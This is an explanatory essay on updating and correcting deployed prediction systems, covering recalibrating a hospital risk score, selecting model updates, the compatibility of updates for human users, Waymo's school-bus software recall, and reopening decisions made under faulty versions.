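Suppose the hospital's inquiry rules out late results and finds that every patient's risk has risen by about the same proportion. The score predicts that 2% of patients will deteriorate, and 2.6% do.

The hospital could multiply every estimate by 1.3, but a patient at 80% would then have a risk of 104%. Statisticians avoid this by working with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. They usually take the logarithm, which can be any number, and add the same amount to every patient's log-odds:

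log-odds of 2%: ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = −3.89

log-odds of 2.6%: ln(0.026 ÷ 0.974) = −3.62

The difference is about 0.27, which multiplies every patient's odds by 1.31. A risk of 80% rises to 84%, and a risk of 8% rises to 10.2% (odds of 0.087 become 0.114).

This calculation treats every patient's risk as close to the average. In the simplified hospital with 9,000 patients at 1% and 1,000 at 11%, a shift of 0.27 would predict about 257 deteriorations, and a shift of 0.28 would bring the total to about 260. In practice, software searches for the shift that makes the totals agree.

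The patient who scored 8% is now above the 10% threshold, so the ward team will visit her. The same is true of everyone who used to score between about 7.8% and 10%. If there are 300 such patients a month, the team's list grows from 1,000 to 1,300, although nobody has changed the threshold.

Whether the hospital should accept the longer list depends on why it chose 10%. If a visit is worth a nurse's time at a 10% risk, the added patients should get one, and the old score wrongly left them out. If the hospital chose 10% because the team can manage only 1,000 visits, it could raise the threshold to 12.7%, which would flag the same patients as before. Doctors and managers should make that choice, which they can do only if the vendor tells them about the recalibration before installing it.

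### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

A single shift works only if the score is wrong in the same direction and to the same degree for everyone. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating prediction models*, developed a way to decide how much of a model to change. It applies to models that add up weighted inputs to get a patient's log-odds. If Z is the log-odds from the original model, the choices are:

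- keep Z
- use a + Z, which moves every patient by the same amount
- use a + bZ, which also spreads the estimates out or pulls them together
- refit the model, with a new weight for every input

A version with more adjustable numbers always fits the new data at least as well, even if the extra numbers are useless. The procedure therefore uses likelihood ratio tests, which measure how much more probable one version makes the observed outcomes than another. On this scale, each useless extra number improves the fit by about 1 on average, so a gain has to be well above that to count as evidence. The test has three steps:

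1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If the gain could easily be chance, keep the original and stop.
2. Compare the refitted model with a + Z. If the gain could easily be chance, use a + Z and stop.
3. Compare the refitted model with a + bZ. If the gain could easily be chance, use a + bZ. Otherwise, use the refitted model.

One of the paper's examples is a model that estimates whether a man's prostate cancer is indolent (poses little danger). Its developers used data from 409 hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Vergouwe and colleagues applied it to 278 men whose cancer had been found in a screening programme, 49% of whom had indolent cancer. Refitting the model added 8 numbers and improved the fit by 326 over the original, so the model clearly needed an update. But compared with a + Z, which adds only a single shift, refitting added 7 numbers and improved the fit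 by only 7.3, almost exactly what chance would produce. The procedure therefore selected the single shift.

The refitted model would have done worse on new patients. It gave much more weight to one measure of the tumour's grade and reversed the direction of another, although the test could not distinguish these changes from noise. After correction for evaluating the model on the same men used to fit it, its calibration slope was 0.86, which means its estimates were too extreme. When only the first 100 men were used, the slope was 0.76. The single shift kept the slope at 1.01.

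This is why frequent refitting on little data can do harm. In simulations with five patients who had the outcome per model weight, the average squared error of the refitted weights was 5 to 30 times as large as with the closed testing procedure. The invented hospital has 260 deteriorations a month, so if its score has 40 inputs, a monthly refit would have 6.5 deteriorations per input, and a monthly refit for a single ward would have fewer than one.

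*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tested the procedure on lung transplant data, once a quarter for 24 quarters. The procedure left the model unchanged 12 times, adjusted only the intercept (the a in the formulas) 3 times, adjusted both a and b 4 times and refitted the whole model 5 times. Always refitting would have replaced 15 numbers every quarter.

The test can still lead to unnecessary updates. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 24 independent tests, the chance of at least one is about 71%. With a lot of data, the test can also lead to a refit that barely improves the model. For a model of serious infections in children with fever, 2,019 new cases were enough to justify refitting, but the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.77. A hospital could reasonably decline that update if the improvement didn't justify the work of testing it and explaining it to staff.

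The procedure assumes that the new cases represent the people on whom the institution will use the model. If a court updated its score using only defendants whom judges had released, the result would apply only to those defendants. The procedure also does not test whether the model needs new inputs or a new target, so it would not have shown that the health score needed changing, because that score predicted cost accurately.

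### When a more accurate version makes decisions worse

A correction can introduce new faults, as happened when Anthropic removed an old workaround in August 2025. It can also do harm even when the new version is better on every measure of the model itself, because people have learned to work with the old version.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to study how updates affect people's decisions. A simulated assistant advised players on whether products were defective, and the players learned from experience when to trust it. An update that made the assistant more accurate could still make the players' decisions worse if the assistant now made mistakes on cases where they had learned to rely on it. The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

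Suppose the benefits agency's model sorts 1,000 files and gets 800 right. All 200 mistakes are in files with missing documents. Caseworkers know this, check those files carefully and catch 150, so 50 mistakes remain. The vendor's new version gets 880 files right. Only 20 of its 120 mistakes are in files with missing documents, and the other 100 are in files where caseworkers have learned to trust the model. If they go on checking as before, they catch 15 mistakes and 105 remain. The model has become more accurate, but the agency makes more than twice as many errors. The new version gets right 700 of the 800 files that the old one got right, so the update's compatibility is 87.5%.

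The agency could have found this out by running old files through both versions and reading the ones that only the new version got wrong. It could then have told caseworkers where to look for these errors. The vendor could also have trained the new version with an extra penalty for such errors, as Bansal and colleagues propose, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. An advance plan approved by a regulator would not remove the problem, because the plan may permit the update even if nobody has told the caseworkers about it.

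### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In November 2025, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repaired a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses. A year later, US regulators were still asking whether the repair had worked.

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a software fault that led its cars to break this rule. Waymo's software already included features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes judged that a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and drove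 the car on while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 30 October a company committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo might have removed the behaviour by rolling back to the release before August, but it would also have lost any other improvements made since.

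By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. Five came after Waymo gave the district an assurance on 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, although some cars may not yet have had the new software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Topka (2025), an official at NHTSA, asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether the company would do so. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its repairs were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

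On 10 December Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall publicly documented a completed repair. Waymo reported no collisions linked to the fault and 12 citations, the last on 14 November.

The violations continued, and Austin had documented 23 by late January 2026 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make recommendations but cannot enforce them, opened its own investigation that month.

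One of the later incidents, in Austin on 12 January, had a different cause. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with no one inside stopped for a school bus and sent the company's remote assistance staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

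The November repair could have worked exactly as Waymo described without preventing this, because a person outside the car made the mistake. Waymo's recall form also describes one way the software could go wrong, while the school district wanted the cars to stay stopped regardless of what might make them move. A company can therefore remove the cause named in its form without fixing the problem that led to the complaint.

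On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was adequate. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* states that most of the incidents identified in the first investigation occurred after Waymo completed the repair on 17 November 2025. NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed, and will also investigate what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September.

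### What counts as proof that a correction worked

NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the software repair doesn't show how well the repair worked, and neither do Waymo's months without a citation. The fault was in use for about two months before the repair was complete, and almost a year then passed before the recall query. If there were 12 incidents in those two months and 18 in the following twelve, 60% of the incidents would have come after the repair, but the monthly number would have fallen from 6 to 1.5. The repair would have greatly reduced the incidents without ending them. The public cannot do this calculation with the real figures because the total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

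Citations are also a weak measure, because someone has to record the violation and the police have to act on it, and few school buses run in the summer holidays. A better measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, so the company seems to have the data.

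It takes time to show that violations have become rare. Suppose the cars meet 2,000 stopped school buses a week. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or 14,000 encounters, a rate of roughly one per 1,200. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that, Waymo would need about 35,000 encounters without a violation, which would take four months of school days, or longer if another violation occurred.

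Replaying recorded encounters through the new software would give an answer much sooner. If the old version drives on and the new version remains stopped in the same situations, the repair has removed that cause. Waymo says it validated the repair before installing it, but the recall form does not describe the tests. A replay would have missed the January incident because it would not have included the employee's wrong answer. Engineers therefore need to follow the replay, which checks the cause, with a count of incidents on real roads to check the result. The count is more convincing if it comes from someone other than Waymo, such as the school districts with cameras on their buses.

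A system's results can also improve after a repair for reasons unrelated to the repair. More than two-thirds of the invented hospital's alarms at two standard deviations are false. If the hospital recalibrated the score after every alarm, the next month's figures would usually look better because chance had made them unusually bad in the month of the alarm. The hospital would credit the recalibration, even though it had made the score slightly wrong.

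To avoid this, the hospital should measure how the uncorrected score performs on new data before it changes anything. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats this advice for researchers who update models. The hospital should also write down in advance what would count as success. It might require an observed-to-expected ratio between 0.9 and 1.1 over the next three months, with no increase in missed deteriorations in any age group. With about 780 deteriorations in three months, chance would rarely move the ratio by more than 7%, so a successful repair should pass and a score that still had the fault should fail. The extra visits after recalibration could also lower the ratio, so the hospital would have to allow for them.

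When a repair is meant to be temporary, it helps to label it that way. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the vehicles had received an "interim remedy", so readers can tell that the company did not yet regard the repair as complete.

### When institutions withdraw a system

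If a system keeps failing after repairs, or if people object to its purpose, the institution may have to withdraw it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 systems that people had campaigned to stop. Of these, 24 had been abandoned by at least one organisation, and the other 16 were still in use.

Most of the organisations that abandoned a system did so by choice, and few explained why. Courts and regulators forced some of the others to stop, which always took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts.

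Johnson and colleagues found that organisations gave up consumer products faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. A chatbot is also easier to switch off than a tool that other procedures depend on. When courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to rush to find another way to assess people. Publicity made a large difference. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool for four years to predict the risk of child maltreatment, and decided to stop two weeks after a news agency published a story about it.

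None of these factors measures how much harm a system does. A harmful but little-known system that an agency has built its work around could therefore last much longer than a less harmful chatbot. The study cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documents.

Repair is sometimes the better choice. After outside researchers found flaws in Epic's sepsis model, the company released a second version with different inputs and a different target, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. That was a much larger correction than the pause in alerts at Michigan. But repair does not address objections to a system's purpose. Tenants who do not want their landlord to scan their faces have no reason to change their minds if the scanner becomes more accurate.

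A system may also remain in use elsewhere after one institution withdraws it. The police in Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, but dozens of other US cities had contracts with the company that made it.

### How repairs can entrench a system

Repairs can also make withdrawal less likely. *Closing the Algorithmic Black Box* describes Carillon's 13 months at RTBF, French-speaking Belgium's public broadcaster, while its data team introduced software that recommended news articles on its website. Many editors were sceptical. They had agreed to the project on condition that the recommendations started at the bottom of the homepage, and then mostly stayed away from the project's meetings.

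The software's first serious fault was recommending old news. Long after the pandemic subsided, it still suggested an article about the launch of the government's COVID-19 app. The team added another algorithm to estimate how long each article would stay relevant and set up a committee with the editors. Some months later, RTBF published articles about a journalist who had killed himself at its headquarters. Next to them, the software recommended only articles about staff well-being and abuse at work, which seemed to imply that the broadcaster was to blame. RTBF switched the software off for a time, added rules to exclude sensitive subjects, and gave editors a way to mark articles that it should never recommend.

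Carillon calls these repairs "patching". Each one dealt with a real problem, but the committee discussed how the software should work and did not discuss whether RTBF should have it. Editors began to suggest improvements, complaints faded, and by the end of Carillon's stay people hardly mentioned the software in meetings. The data team had worried that faults would give opponents an argument for ending the project, but it had more support after the faults than before.

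The software improved and editors gained more control over it, so one could see this as a success. Carillon's evidence comes mostly from people who supported the project, at a single organisation, so it is hard to know whether the remaining sceptics had changed their minds or given up. But the case shows that an institution can correct every fault it finds without ever deciding whether the system is worth keeping. It could avoid this by setting a limit in advance. For example, after a third serious repair in a year, someone outside the project would have to compare keeping the system, including the cost of repairs, with doing without it.

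### Reopening decisions made under the faulty version

Repairing a system protects the people it assesses from then on, but does nothing for the applicant who already lost her emergency payment. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations that stopped using an algorithm did not reconsider its past decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at rejected CVs, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations.

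British exam boards withdrew all the A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned and replaced them with grades based on teachers' assessments. This was relatively easy, because the boards knew who all the students were and the teachers' assessments already existed. A settlement in Idaho restored people's earlier home care budgets. In Arkansas, three people whose care an algorithm had severely cut received $460,000 in total, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing.

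To reopen decisions without waiting for people to sue, an institution needs a record of each one.

| What the institution records | What it can do with the record |
|---|---|
| The date, model version and full configuration | Find the decisions made while the fault was present |
| The inputs as the system received them | Run the case again |
| The output and the threshold | See whether the corrected system gives a different result |
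| What staff decided, and why | Separate decisions that depended on the output from those that did not |
| The person's contact details and what happened next | Reach the people affected and estimate what they lost |

Suppose the benefits agency finds that a faulty prompt was in use for six weeks, during which the model flagged 900 applications. The agency runs them again with the corrected prompt, and 500 are no longer flagged. Investigators had refused 60 of these. The notes show that 15 of the refusals had nothing to do with the flag, so the agency needs to reopen the remaining 45. The other 440 applicants were paid late, and the agency may owe some of them compensation.

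Without these records, the agency would have to reopen every refusal or wait for complaints.

The agency may also find that the faulty prompt let through 80 applications that the corrected one would flag. It could reasonably decide not to reopen those cases, since the applicants did not cause the fault and have probably spent the money. It should make that decision openly, before officials see whose cases are involved.

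Rerunning old cases through the corrected system will not always find the errors. If the inputs were wrong, the system will repeat the mistake unless the institution also has the right values. A hospital whose laboratory results arrived late would need both the incomplete data used to calculate the score and the results that came in afterwards. A language model may give a different answer each time, so an agency that uses one should run each file several times. In either case, a person should make the new decision, because an institution that has just found one fault in its system has good reason not to rely on that system to decide appeals.

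Detailed records also put people's privacy at risk, and data protection rules may require an institution to delete them. A sensible minimum is to keep records for the longest time a fault could take to detect, plus the time people have to appeal. If the lender whose alarm goes off only after 28 months deleted applications after a year, it could not reopen the cases of borrowers it refused in the first 16 months.
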